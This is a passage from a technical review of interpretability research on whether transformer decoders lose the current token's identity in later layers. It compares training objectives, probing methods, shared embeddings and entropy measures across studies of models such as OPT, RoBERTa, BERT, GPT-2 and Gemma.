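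## Do encoders and decoders differ because of their training objective?

Badger's autoencoders kept far more of a text in one vector than a next-token model of the same size, so the training objective can greatly affect what a transformer retains. Wang and colleagues' argument depends on a more specific effect, that next-token training makes a token's own identity harder to read in the late layers. Voita and colleagues ran a partly controlled test of this six years earlier. Token identity did become harder to read in the late layers of their next-token model, but the rest of their results don't match the curves for OPT-2.7b and RoBERTa-large.

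### One architecture, three objectives

The experiments compared small transformers with six layers, 512 numbers per vector and a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. One model learned to predict the next token, another to restore masked tokens, and a third to translate from English. All three were trained on the same English sentences and started from the same random weights. The findings held for translation into German and French, for datasets of 2.5 million to 38 million sentences, and for different random starting weights.

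In the translation model, an encoder reads the English sentence and a decoder uses the encoder's final vectors to write the translation. The comparison uses only the encoder. Training never scores the encoder's final vectors on predicting a particular token, so they only have to be useful to the decoder.

The models differ in more than their training objective, although Voita's (2019) blog post about the study, *Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, describes the objective as the only difference. Only the next-token model has a causal mask. The masked model also trained for a fixed one million steps, while the others trained until they stopped improving. Comparing the translation encoder with the masked model gives the cleanest test of the objective, because both can use the whole sentence.

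### Estimating information by clustering

To estimate own-token information, the team collected vectors for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens at each layer. They used k-means clustering to sort these into 10,000 groups of nearby vectors, then replaced each vector with its group number. Mutual information between group numbers and tokens is easy to calculate from counts. The estimate is highest when each group contains only one token, because the group number then identifies the token, and zero when every group contains the same mixture of tokens.

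The weakness of this method is that k-means groups vectors by whatever makes them differ most. Suppose "ferry" and "train" are equally common and each vector has two numbers. The first is +1 for "ferry" and −1 for "train". The second is +10 or −10, depending on something in the context unrelated to the token. With two groups, k-means splits the vectors by the second number, so the estimate is 0 bits. A linear probe would recover the full bit from the first number. If the next layer shrinks the second number to ±0.1, the estimate rises to 1 bit, although the vector has gained no information about the token.

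The real case is less extreme because it has 10,000 groups for 1,000 tokens. But the estimate still depends on how prominent a token's identity is in the vector, whereas Wang and colleagues' decoder tests whether the identity can be extracted linearly. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information is hard to estimate from samples for vectors of this size, and they used other methods for the rest of the study.

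The restriction to frequent tokens may also exaggerate the fall. In the next-token and translation models, the vectors of frequent tokens change more from layer to layer than those of rare ones. The blog post *interpreting GPT* gives an example from GPT-2, applying the model's output matrix to the vectors at intermediate layers to check how highly the input token ranks. Most input tokens fall in rank soon after the first layer, but the rarer word "plasma" stays unusually high. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because "G" and "PT", the two pieces of "GPT", fall in rank even at their first appearance in a passage.

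### The three curves

Information about the input token falls steadily with depth in the next-token model and much less sharply in the translation encoder. In the masked model, it falls at first and then recovers in the top two layers. For this measurement, the masked model received the original text with no tokens masked or replaced.

A second test gave nearly the same curves. For each of 100 words, the team took 1,000 vectors of the word and added 9,000 vectors of the ten tokens with the most similar embeddings. For "is", these might include "are", "was" and "were". They then found the nearest neighbours of each of the word's vectors and counted how many belonged to the same word. About 10% would by chance. The similar results make it unlikely that the curves depend on details of the clustering, such as the number of groups. But this test also relies on distances between vectors, so a large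 irrelevant component would distort its results in the same way.

These results contradict both shapes that Wang and colleagues reported. The decoder has no initial rise, and the masked model doesn't decline steadily to the last layer. Only the decoder's late fall appears in both studies.

The missing rise fits the suspicion that OPT-2.7b's low starting score came from how Wang and colleagues trained their linear decoder. Short input vectors can slow such training, but clustering and nearest-neighbour search involve no training, and multiplying all the vectors by ten wouldn't change their results. This support is only indirect, because the models differ greatly in size.

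### Why would masked training bring the token back?

Masked training teaches a model to predict the token at a given position from the final vector at that same position. In unaltered text, that token is the input token, so a model that computes its prediction in the top layers will make the input token more prominent there.

Voita and colleagues separated the input token from the correct answer by looking only at positions where the training procedure had substituted a random token. For example, if "blue" replaces "left" in "The ferry left at noon", the input at that position is "blue" and the correct answer is "left". Across such positions, information about the input token falls with depth while information about the correct answer rises, so the top layers are evidently building a prediction. When the text is unaltered, the prediction usually matches the input, so information about the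 prediction is measured as information about the input.

The masked model has to check the words it is given against their context, rather than just copy them, because training leaves as many of the chosen tokens unchanged as it replaces with random ones. An ordinary word at a scored position is therefore the correct answer only about half the time. This may partly explain the two stages that Voita and colleagues describe, in which the lower layers gather context and the upper layers determine the token. Information about the neighbouring tokens rises until the second layer and then declines, which also fits this description.

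They also infer that the information recovered at the top must have come from other positions. This inference is valid for the substituted positions, because "left" is no longer there, but not for unaltered text. In unaltered text, the vector may have held the token's identity throughout, and the top layers may only have made it more prominent, as in the example with ±10 and ±0.1.

### The information-bottleneck account

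Voita and colleagues interpret the curves through the information bottleneck, a principle that Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999. If X is the input, Y is what the model has to predict and R is the representation, the best representation maximises

I(R; Y) − β I(R; X)

The first term rewards information about the output, and the second penalizes information about the input, with weight β. The output therefore determines which details of the input are worth keeping. If "left" and "departed" made exactly the same continuations likely, a next-token model could discard the difference between them. A translation encoder would benefit more from keeping it, because the decoder might need it to choose between two German verbs.

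However, later positions also use the vector at "left". A detail that is irrelevant to the next token may still matter for a token twenty places later, so the principle doesn't determine exactly what a single position should drop.

Neither next-token nor masked training includes the principle's second term, since both reward only correct predictions. A vector that predicts "at" well and also stores "left" has the same loss as one that predicts "at" equally well but has dropped "left". The objective explains why information about the output accumulates, but the decline in information about the input must have another cause, such as competition for room in the vector.

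Voita and colleagues cite Zhang and Bowman's finding that words were easier to identify from untrained LSTMs, an older kind of language network, than from trained ones. Voita and colleagues take this to mean that only training forces a network to forget. But the current token also became harder to read in deeper layers of Kim's untrained transformer, so training can't account for the entire decline. Voita's blog post presents the bottleneck as a point of view on the results, which seems fair.

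### BERT shows no recovery at the top

If masked training restores the token in the last layers, larger masked models should show this too. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested the 12-layer BERT-Base on 408 sentence pairs from news text. For each layer, they trained a linear map to predict the input vector at a position from that layer's vector at the same position. They then checked whether the prediction was closer to the correct input vector than to any other in the same text.

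The success rate declines with depth but is still 93% at the last layer. Without the learned map, the vectors stay close to their inputs up to layer 4, then the success rate falls roughly linearly. Neither success rate recovers in the top layers. The performance of Li and Subramani's probes for dictionary forms also fell steadily in BERT-Base. The BERT evidence therefore fits RoBERTa-large's steady decline better than it fits the results from the six-layer masked model.

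The 93% is easier to reach than it sounds because the map only has to pick the right token from those in the text. For an average text of 58 tokens, this takes less than 6 bits of information, compared with about 15 bits for picking from BERT's whole vocabulary of some 30,000. BERT's input vectors also include position, so the map could identify the right token partly from its position. Brunner and colleagues reply that, according to other research, BERT discards much of its position information after layer 3, while their success rate stays high.

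A map trained at layer 1 gets less than 70% right when tested at layers 11 and 12, but one trained at layer 12 gets 94% right at that layer and does even better at most earlier layers. So the last layer still holds the token's identity in a form that earlier layers share, while some of the forms available early on have disappeared or changed.

A token can also remain identifiable when it makes up little of its own vector. Brunner and colleagues measured how sensitive each vector is to small changes in each input token. After the first layer, the token at the vector's own position typically accounts for 31% of the total sensitivity. Its share drops to 14% by layer 6 and 11% by layer 12. In the last two layers, some other token has a larger share at 30% of positions, yet the linear map still identifies most of the tokens at those positions. A method that depends on what is prominent in a vector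 could therefore show a much steeper loss of token information than a linear probe does.

It is unclear why BERT shows no visible recovery. BERT and RoBERTa both have a small extra network between the last layer and the output matrix, and some of the reconstruction might happen there, where the probes don't measure it. BERT was also trained to judge whether one passage follows another, using only the vector at a special marker. Brunner and colleagues suspect that this second objective altered BERT's last layer, where maps trained at layer 11 suddenly do worse. RoBERTa was trained without that objective, so the objective can't explain RoBERTa-large's decline.

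### Modern matched models

Weller and colleagues trained matched pairs of encoders and decoders, which would allow a much better comparison than OPT-2.7b and RoBERTa-large. They also published 236 training checkpoints of each model. But they evaluated the models on tasks such as classification and retrieval, and didn't measure how well tokens can be recovered at each layer.

*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) compares the two objectives in models of equal size, but it has the same limitation, because task scores don't show what information each layer holds. For example, models with 210 million parameters average about 85% on three sentence-classification tasks after masked training and 83% after next-token training.

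Diffusion language models generate text by filling in many masked positions over several rounds, and their training resembles masked-token training more than next-token training. Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, compared three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, trained by next-token prediction; LLaDA, trained by diffusion; and Dream, which started from Qwen2.5's weights and then trained as a diffusion model. *DiffRetriever* (2026), a study of text retrieval, treats Dream and Qwen2.5 as its closest comparison between the two kinds of training because they share an architecture and starting weights.

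Goel and colleagues measured how much each layer changes the direction of a token's vector. In LLaDA, the cosine similarity between consecutive layers stays above 0.95 through layer 13 and is lowest in the last eight layers. Neither Qwen2.5 nor Dream has this plateau, and their curves are very similar. Because Dream's latest training objective is the same as LLaDA's, this suggests that a model's latest objective doesn't determine the pattern.

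This is weaker evidence about token recovery than it may appear. Small changes add up, so if each of 12 steps has a similarity of 0.95 and turns the vector in a new direction, the similarity between the first and last vectors is only about 0.54. A linear probe might not be affected at all, because it can compensate for a rotation that is the same for every token. Dream also still uses the vector at one position to predict the token at the next, as Qwen2.5 does, so the part of the objective that matters most here hasn't changed.

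Earlier training can have lasting effects on encoders too. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) gave a 22-layer encoder a causal mask and trained it to predict the next token in French biomedical text. They then trained it for a shorter period with its original mask and objective. The resulting model differed from an encoder given only masked training on the same text, most of all in layers 0 to 7, where the difference was more than nine times as large as that from changing the random seed.

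The detour raised the average score on eight biomedical tasks by 2.8 points. The gain disappeared when the researchers froze layers 0 to 7 during the next-token phase, but not when they froze layers 8 to 14. So next-token training doesn't act only on the late layers, where Wang and colleagues place its effect. The attention mask and the objective changed together in this experiment too. Touchent and de la Clergerie attribute the changes to the number of positions scored, which also differs between the two kinds of training. Next-token training scores every position, while masked training scores only 15% to 30%.

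### What else differs between OPT-2.7b and RoBERTa-large?

| | OPT-2.7b | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Current and earlier positions | Whole text |
| Parameters | 2.7 billion | 355 million |
| Layers | 32 | 24 |
| Numbers per vector | 2,560 | 1,024 |
| Training text | About 180 billion tokens, including books, web pages and Reddit | About 160 gigabytes of books, news and web pages |
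| Tokeniser | GPT-2's method, about 50,000 entries | The same method, about 50,000 entries |
| Normalisation | Before each attention or feed-forward step | After each step |

Of the differences between the models, only the tokeniser is very unlikely to explain the different curves. Where the models normalise could matter a good deal. RoBERTa-large adds each step's output to the vector and then rescales the sum, whereas OPT-2.7b rescales only the copy that goes into the step, so the running sum can grow.

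Suppose, as a simplification, that the embedding has length 1 and every step adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything already there. In a model like OPT-2.7b, the sum has length 3 after eight steps (four layers), and the embedding makes up a third of that length. If the model instead rescales the sum to length 1 after every step, the embedding shrinks by a factor of √2 each time, to a sixteenth of its original length after eight steps. Trained layers can write the token's identity back in, so real models needn't follow these figures, but a steady decline like RoBERTa-large's could come partly from the model's normalisation.

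Li and Subramani's results suggest that the placement of normalisation may have little effect in practice. BERT-Base normalises after each step and GPT-2-Small normalises before each step, and their curves for dictionary forms are nearly the same. However, the two models also differ in mask, objective and data, so the effects of these differences might cancel out.

Models vary a lot even within each type. *Where meaning lives* (2026) examined how easily features of word meaning can be read at each layer. Decoders more often peak in the middle layers, with steeper declines on either side, but this difference is smaller than the variation between individual models, and some decoders have profiles as broad as those of encoders. Comparing one encoder with one decoder therefore can't show what is typical of either type, whatever causes the difference.

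The available comparisons control for different things:

| Models compared | Mask | Objective | Size | Training text | Own-token curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7b and RoBERTa-large (Wang and colleagues) | Different | Different | Different | Different | Yes |
| Next-token and masked models (Voita and colleagues) | Different | Different | Same | Same | Yes |
| Translation and masked encoders (Voita and colleagues) | Same | Different | Same | Same English text, plus translations | Yes |
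| Paired decoders and encoders (Weller and colleagues) | Different | Different | Same | Same | No |
| Qwen2.5 and Dream (Goel and colleagues) | Different | Different | Same | Additional text for Dream | No |

Only the third row compares training objectives without also changing the mask. Both models see the whole sentence, but the curve falls mildly after translation training, while it dips and recovers after masked training. This comparison doesn't show whether the steep fall in the next-token model comes from its objective or its causal mask.

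Researchers can't settle that by training a next-token model without the causal mask, because attention could then copy the answer from the next position. But Weller and colleagues have trained something close to it. They took their finished decoders and trained them further as encoders, on 50 billion tokens of text with some tokens masked. The models predicted each masked token from the vector one position to its left, which kept the objective close to the original. These models can draw on the whole text, but their final vectors still have to predict the next token. The late fall should therefore remain if that requirement causes it, and weaken if the causal mask does.

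The test would require only training probes on existing models. Its drawback is that 50 billion tokens is about 2.5% of the text these decoders had already learned from, and Dream suggests that early training is hard to undo. A cleaner experiment would train two models of the same size from scratch on the same text, both with a causal mask. One would learn to restore masked tokens at their own positions, and the other would be an ordinary decoder. The models would then differ in which token the final vector is used to predict.

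## Why might predicting the next token make a decoder drop the current one?

Wang and colleagues don't explain why information about the current token would compete with information about the next one. Next-token training doesn't directly penalise keeping the current token's information, so something else must cause the competition. Part of a possible mechanism follows from how decoders work, but the rest is inference, and the evidence for it is mixed.

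### Two jobs that become one

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz note that a decoder uses the vector at each position both to predict the next token and as input to attention at later positions. In "The ferry left at noon", the vector at "left" must help predict "at" and may also be needed for the computation at "noon".

Attention in each layer uses the vectors from the layer before, so no attention step uses the last layer's output. The last layer's output vector at "left" is therefore used only to predict the next token, "at".

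Next-token prediction would make a decoder drop the current token only if later positions no longer need the token's identity and keeping it interferes with the prediction.

Later positions can use a token's vector through the last layer, while recoverability in OPT-2.7b starts to fall around the middle. But later positions could have received the information they use well before the end. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested this by picking one layer, replacing the vectors at all earlier positions with random vectors of the same length, and letting the model continue. Three 32-layer models named capital cities as well as before if the replacement came in the top 30% of layers. For a maths model adding and subtracting single digits, it had to come in the top 10%. When Mistral-7B and Yi-6B answered questions about a paragraph, replacement at any layer lowered accuracy.

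Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B at earlier positions only and measured the change at later ones. Apart from a few layers at the very top, skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on later positions. Yet these layers mattered as much as earlier ones for the prediction at the current position. The main results, which come from only ten maths problems, suggest that later positions make little use of what the late layers add. But they don't show that later positions no longer need the token's identity, because skipping a layer leaves what earlier layers added in the sum. Substituting random vectors removes that too, which may be why that test gives a later cut-off on some tasks.

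Another of their measurements fits the "forgetting" account badly. After the first few layers, the rest of the first half mostly adds vectors that point against the existing sum, which tends to erase what is there. Layers from the middle onwards mostly reinforce the sum. OPT-2.7b's curve would suggest the reverse, although the direction of the whole sum needn't change in the same way as the part that identifies the token.

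Researchers can also train a model without rewarding the second job. Normally, if the model mispredicts the word after "noon", training also adjusts how it computes the vector at "left", because attention drew on that vector. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) blocked this adjustment, so training shaped each vector only for its own next token. They were testing whether models normally pre-cache, meaning that they store features only later positions need. They found clear pre-caching in a synthetic task. On ordinary text, the results mostly favoured an alternative, in which the features that help predict the next token are also the ones later positions need, though pre-caching increased with model size. If the two jobs mostly need the same features, little changes when the second one ends.

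### Shared embeddings and the risk of repetition

The clearest case of interference occurs in models that use the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens. Write e(v) for the embedding of vocabulary entry v, and suppose the final vector at "left" is

r = a·e("left") + b·e("at")

The score for each entry is e(v)·r. If all embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, "left" scores a, "at" scores b and everything else scores 0. The model therefore favours repeating "left" unless b is larger than a. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the softmax gives these probabilities:

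| a (current token) | b (next token) | Probability of "left" | Probability of "at" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 12 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 12 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 12 | Almost 0 | 0.76 |

The model could raise b instead of lowering a, but most decoders limit this by rescaling the final vector before scoring. If r must have length 12, b can be 12 when a = 0. When a = b, each can be only 8.5, and the probability of "at" drops to 0.08. A learned scale factor can make up for the smaller b, but it also raises the score for "left".

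When a model has separate input and output vectors, the input embedding of "left" doesn't have to raise the output score for "left", so a larger scale factor would solve the problem. Other things being equal, models with shared embeddings should therefore suppress the current token more.

Real embeddings can't all be at right angles, because there are far more tokens than dimensions. More importantly, the model can suppress a token without destroying the information about which token it was. If a is −5, the model is less likely to repeat "left", but a linear probe can identify the token as easily as if a were +5. The example therefore gives more reason to expect a lower output score for the current token than to expect the token to be harder to recover.

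*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and Gemma among the models that share input and output embeddings, and Pythia, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 among those that don't. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) adds Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 to the models that share them. OPT-2.7b also shares them in its standard release.

Li and Subramani's probes for dictionary forms allow a rough check. Between the embedding and the last layer, probe accuracy falls by 0.31 in GPT-2-Small and 0.21 in Gemma-2-2B, which each share their input and output embeddings. It falls by 0.21 in Pythia-6.9B, 0.11 in Llama-3-8B and 0.07 in OLMo-2-7B, which don't. The drop is larger on average in the models that share, as predicted, but those models are also the smallest. Small models have more reason to share because it saves a larger fraction of their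 parameters. Lopardo and colleagues calculate that embeddings make up 73% of the parameters in the smallest Pythia model but only 9% in the version with 2.8 billion.

BERT-Base is a problem for the prediction. It also shares embeddings, but it predicts the token at the same position, so sharing should help preserve an unmasked token, yet its accuracy falls by 0.35. BERT's extra network before the output matrix may weaken the effect of sharing on the last layer, but something else evidently makes tokens harder to read from that layer.

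Lopardo and colleagues studied a better pair, two versions of OLMo-1B that share the same core architecture but were trained on different versions of a dataset. In the version with separate embeddings, the average cosine similarity between a token's input and output vectors is only 0.012. This supports the premise that an input embedding needn't raise its own token's output score. They didn't measure how easily the current token can be read at each layer, which a probe on the two models would show.

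### What the logit lens misses

In the 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to the hidden state at each layer to rank the whole vocabulary. In GPT-2's early layers, the top-ranked token is sometimes nonsense and sometimes a simple guess at the next token, but almost never the input token. Nostalgebraist suggests that the model converts its input immediately because it has a limited number of layers in which to turn one token into the next.

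Probe results differ from those of the logit lens. A quarter of the way through GPT-2-Small, Li and Subramani's linear probe still identified 74% of dictionary forms. The two results are compatible because the logit lens isn't trained to find the current token and measures each token only along that token's output vector. Suppose the first layer cancels e("left") and adds a different vector that occurs only with "left" and has little effect on any output score. The lens would no longer show "left", but a probe could learn the new vector and identify the token every time.

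An addendum to the post also softens the original claim. The input token often ranks in the hundreds or thousands among about 50,000 tokens, so the lens itself still detects traces of it.

Other models behave differently. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, a small relative of OPT-2.7b, the lens's top entry is often the input token in more than half of the layers. If OPT-2.7b is similar, its current token stays prominent for much of the network, and the low starting point in Wang and colleagues' curve looks even more like a product of their decoder.

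Belrose and colleagues also found that layers represent the same features in different ways, so applying the output matrix to earlier layers, as the logit lens does, can give misleading results. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32. Their tuned lens applies a learned linear map and offset to each layer's vectors before using the output matrix. They trained it to match the model's final prediction, so it shows more accurately how that prediction forms but is no better at finding the current token.

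Lopardo and colleagues applied the tuned lens to their OLMo-1B pair. At the input layer, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final one was 9.2 bits with shared embeddings and 7.0 bits without. This measure is zero when two distributions are identical. The gap narrowed in later layers. A model with shared embeddings seems to start further from its final prediction, but this result doesn't show whether it drops the current token.

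### How the prediction forms

Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, used the logit lens to follow the input token and the actual next token through the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. Across 1,000 Wikipedia sequences, they counted how often each token appeared in the lens's top five. The input token dominates in early layers and the next token in late layers, with the change around layer 17. In between, often neither token is in the top five.

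Different tokens change at very different layers. In one passage about a "musical chord", the lens shows "musical" at that word's position until layer 20, then switches to "instrument", a plausible but wrong prediction of the next token. At "chord", the lens no longer shows the input token by layer 11. A curve averaged over tokens can therefore look gradual even if individual tokens change abruptly.

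Lys and colleagues argue that the leftover input token interferes with the prediction. To reduce this leftover in small GPT-2-style models, they multiplied the existing sum by a factor below 1 before adding a layer's output. When they had the model learn where to do this, the scaling ended up at the last layer, where the leftover should be least useful under the two-jobs account. Scores on four text benchmarks rose by 0.3 to 0.8 points, for example from 28.46 to 28.75 on WikiText.

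These gains are small, and the method shrinks everything in the sum, including the prediction so far. When a single layer was instead chosen in advance, the first worked best. The sum there is little more than the embedding, so the benefit may come from a better balance between the embedding and the first layer's output.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, give a broader account based on GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models. They deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones. The middle layers tolerated this well, but changing the first layer was catastrophic. From these and other measurements, they propose four overlapping stages:

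1. **Detokenisation.** Attention focuses on nearby tokens, and the model combines pieces of words and names.
2. **Feature engineering.** The model builds up information about meaning and context, but the logit lens shows little progress towards a prediction.
3. **Prediction ensembling.** From about the middle, many components jointly turn these features into candidates for the next token.
4. **Residual sharpening.** The last layers adjust the probabilities and remove features that are no longer useful.

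Busigin and Pinter have since supported the first stage with experiments on individual components. They also showed that a probe can predict from early-layer activity alone whether a model will assemble a word successfully. Given one success and one failure, the probe ranks the success higher 94% to 97% of the time.

The last stage could explain late forgetting. Lad and colleagues classified neurons in the feed-forward steps by their effect on output scores. "Prediction neurons" strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, and "suppression neurons" strongly lower them. Prediction neurons become common around the middle of the network and peak about 85% of the way through. In the final layers, suppression neurons outnumber them.

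But a suppression neuron might lower the score of any unwanted candidate, not only the current token. In some Pythia models, the prediction becomes less certain in the final layers, which suggests that part of this suppression corrects overconfidence. The researchers describe the removal of old features as a hypothesis, and counting neurons can't show that the current token is among the features removed.

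### Where does information about the next token peak?

If information about the next token replaces information about the current one, then information about the next token should keep increasing through the last layer. Two studies from 2025 reach different conclusions about whether it does.

Chang, Deng and Chen (2025) fine-tuned four models and estimated how much information the final position holds about the correct next token. In *The Generalization Ridge*, they report that this information peaks before the last layers. These are their results for the last three layers of GPT-2 Small, which had to continue number sequences. The numbers wrap around at 13 in the familiar problems, as in training, and at a different value in the unfamiliar ones.

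| Layer | Estimated information | Accuracy, familiar problems | Accuracy, unfamiliar problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.272 | 53% | 57% |
| 11 | 0.248 | 79% | 53% |
| 12 | 0.019 | 93% | 50% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that the middle layers hold general knowledge and the last layers memorise patterns from training. The drop on unfamiliar problems gives this some support, but the information estimate can't be an accurate measure of what the last layer holds. The familiar problems have 13 equally likely answers, or 3.7 bits of uncertainty. Fano's inequality implies that 93% accuracy requires at least 3.1 bits of information about the answer.

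The discrepancy comes from the estimator. It takes the vectors from a sample of 100 examples, scales each to length 1 and computes the similarity of every pair as exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between them. It does the same for the embeddings of the correct next tokens, then calculates an entropy from each table of similarities and a third from the two combined. The result is high if the vectors are well spread out and examples with similar vectors have similar next-token embeddings.

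Suppose there are only two examples, with the answers "ferry" and "train", whose embeddings are at right angles. If the model's two vectors are also at right angles, the estimate is 0.81 bits. If they are only 6 degrees apart, it is 0.03 bits. A linear decoder could tell them apart perfectly in both cases, so the true figure is 1 bit. The estimate could therefore collapse in the last layer just because the vectors there point in similar directions. Two other similarity formulas gave the same trend, but they also depend on how alike the vectors are.

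Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, found the opposite pattern in an 8-layer decoder trained on web text. They divided each layer's vectors into blocks of 16 positions and trained a network to summarise each block as one of a limited set of codes. They did the same for single vectors from the last layer, which determine the model's next-token probabilities. They then estimated the mutual information between the block codes and the single-vector codes by counting. It was highest for the last layer and the most recent block.

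That result follows partly from the setup. The most recent block of the last layer contains the vector that the target code summarises, so the two must share a lot of information. More generally, the last vector fully determines the model's prediction, so no earlier layer can hold more information about that prediction. The last layer also scored highest when the target came from the following position, which its block doesn't contain. But the codes still summarise vectors from the same layer, which are likely to be similar in ways that have little to do with prediction.

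| | Chang and colleagues | Ustaomeroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Information about | The correct next token | The model's own last-layer vector |
| Measured in | The vector at the final position | Blocks of 16 positions |
| Estimated from | Similarities between examples | Counts of codes |
| Highest | Before the last layers | In the last layer |

The studies don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. Neither is a good guide to how much information the last layer holds about the actual next token. Linear probes measure this more directly, and in both Kim's results and those of Feucht and colleagues, the next token becomes easier to predict with depth.

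### What would show that one causes the other?

In Gemma-2-2B, the next token becomes more prominent as the current one fades, and Voita and colleagues found a similar exchange in their next-token model. But these two trends could occur independently. In Kim's random network, the current token becomes harder to read even though the model is learning nothing about the next. Lys and colleagues' measure also makes some exchange unavoidable, because it uses only the lens's top five tokens, and any token that enters the top five pushes another out.

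Restoring the current token in the late layers of a trained model would test this explanation better than deleting it there. Deletion probably wouldn't improve prediction even if the explanation is right, because training would already have removed anything that was harmful and easy to remove. Researchers could measure how strongly the middle layers represent the current token, restore it to that strength in the late layers, and compare the effect with that of adding a random vector of the same length. If the token interferes with prediction, restoring it should raise next-token loss more than adding the random vector does. If the shared-embedding argument is also right, many of the new errors should be repetitions of the current token.

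Another test would be to train a model to predict the next token while keeping the current one readable in its final vector. If it predicts as well as an otherwise identical model trained without that requirement, next-token prediction doesn't force a decoder to drop the current token. Wang and colleagues have already trained OPT-2.7b to make its tokens more recoverable, so an easy first step would be to measure its next-token loss before and after that training, and compare the change with the change from ordinary training on the same articles.

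Wu and colleagues' training method could test whether the current token stays readable in the middle layers because later positions use it. If so, the token should become less readable at an earlier layer in a model whose training ignores that use. But none of these experiments would separate the effect of next-token prediction from that of the causal mask.

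## Do entropy and geometry measurements show the same curve?

Wang and colleagues write that the inverted U in OPT-2.7b is "aligned with previous study", citing *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025). That paper reports that a layer's usefulness for tasks such as classifying texts peaks in the middle layers. Its closest equivalent to an information measure, prompt entropy, dips in the middle layers of decoder-only models. Neither measures how easily a decoder could recover the input tokens.

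### Task scores peak where entropy dips

Skean and colleagues used each layer's vectors to represent whole texts and tested those vectors on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. Ten tasks involved classification, nine involved judging how similar two sentences are, and the rest involved clustering, reranking search results or spotting matching pairs. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

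The better performance of intermediate layers is weak support for an inverted U in token recovery, because a layer can represent a text's topic well without preserving its exact words. It also doesn't support a contrast between encoders and decoders, since intermediate layers did best in decoders, in the encoder BERT and in Mamba, which processes text recurrently instead of using attention.

Prompt entropy measures how evenly the vectors of one text spread over different directions. Stack the text's vectors at one layer as the rows of a matrix Z and compute K = ZZᵀ, the table of dot products between every pair of vectors. Let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of K, and divide each by their total to get shares pᵢ that sum to one. Each share is the fraction of the vectors' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The general formula is

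S_α = (1 / (1 − α)) log Σ pᵢ^α

As α approaches 1, the value Skean and colleagues typically use, this becomes the familiar

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

On Wikipedia text, entropy dips strongly in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, a decoder. It stays high throughout BERT-Base, and Mamba's curve is flatter than Pythia's. The dip is deeper in larger Pythia models and deepens during training. Layers of Pythia-410M with lower entropy tend to have better task scores. If entropy measured the amount of information kept, Pythia's middle layers would keep the least, which is the reverse of what Wang and colleagues propose for decoders.

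### Low entropy doesn't mean lost tokens

The entropy formula uses the vectors but not the tokens they belong to. Suppose a text has three tokens with the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each direction has a share of ⅓, so the entropy is log 3, or 1.10 nats, the maximum for three vectors. If the first vector becomes 100 times as long, the shares change to 0.9998, 0.0001 and 0.0001, and the entropy falls to 0.002 nats. But the three vectors are still at right angles, and a linear decoder can identify every token as reliably as before.

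High entropy doesn't guarantee that the tokens are readable either. If a layer shuffled the three original vectors among the positions at random, the entropy would still be log 3, but the token at a position could no longer be identified from the vector there.

The text also affects the measured entropy. When Skean and colleagues replaced random tokens with other tokens from the same text, the added repetition lowered entropy in the middle layers. If a text were just one word repeated, all its embeddings would be identical, ignoring position, and the entropy at layer 0 would be zero, even though a probe would still identify the word correctly every time.

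Skean and colleagues offer a theorem stating that a representation's information about its input can't exceed the representation's entropy, which they interpret as matrix-based entropy calculated across texts. The inequality holds for ordinary entropy but can fail for matrix-based entropy. If a model represents three equally likely texts as (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), all three vectors lie along one direction, so the matrix-based entropy is zero. But each vector still identifies its text, so the representation carries 1.58 bits of information about the input.

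### One very long vector

The three-vector example is close to what happens in real decoders. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured six decoders, including Pythia, Llama 3 and Gemma models, on maths problems. At one layer, usually an early one, the first token's vector typically becomes 1,000 to 10,000 times longer. Researchers call such extreme values massive activations. Entropy drops at the same layer, and the correlation between the two changes averages −0.9 across models.

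Many attention heads also start putting much of their weight on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. The first token contributes almost nothing to the heads' output, so a head that attends mostly to it has little effect.

The researchers proved that a sufficiently long vector must lower entropy. Let M be the first vector's squared length and R the sum of the others' squared lengths. The largest eigenvalue is the most squared length that any single direction can capture. The first vector's own direction captures all of M, plus a fraction a of R that depends on how closely the other vectors line up with it. The largest share is therefore at least

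(M + aR) / (M + R)

In the example, M = 10,000, R = 2 and a = 0, which gives the 0.9998 above.

An experiment on Llama 3 8B supports the causal claim. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first layer's feed-forward output at the first position only. The long vector never formed, the attention sinks disappeared, and entropy stayed at about 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

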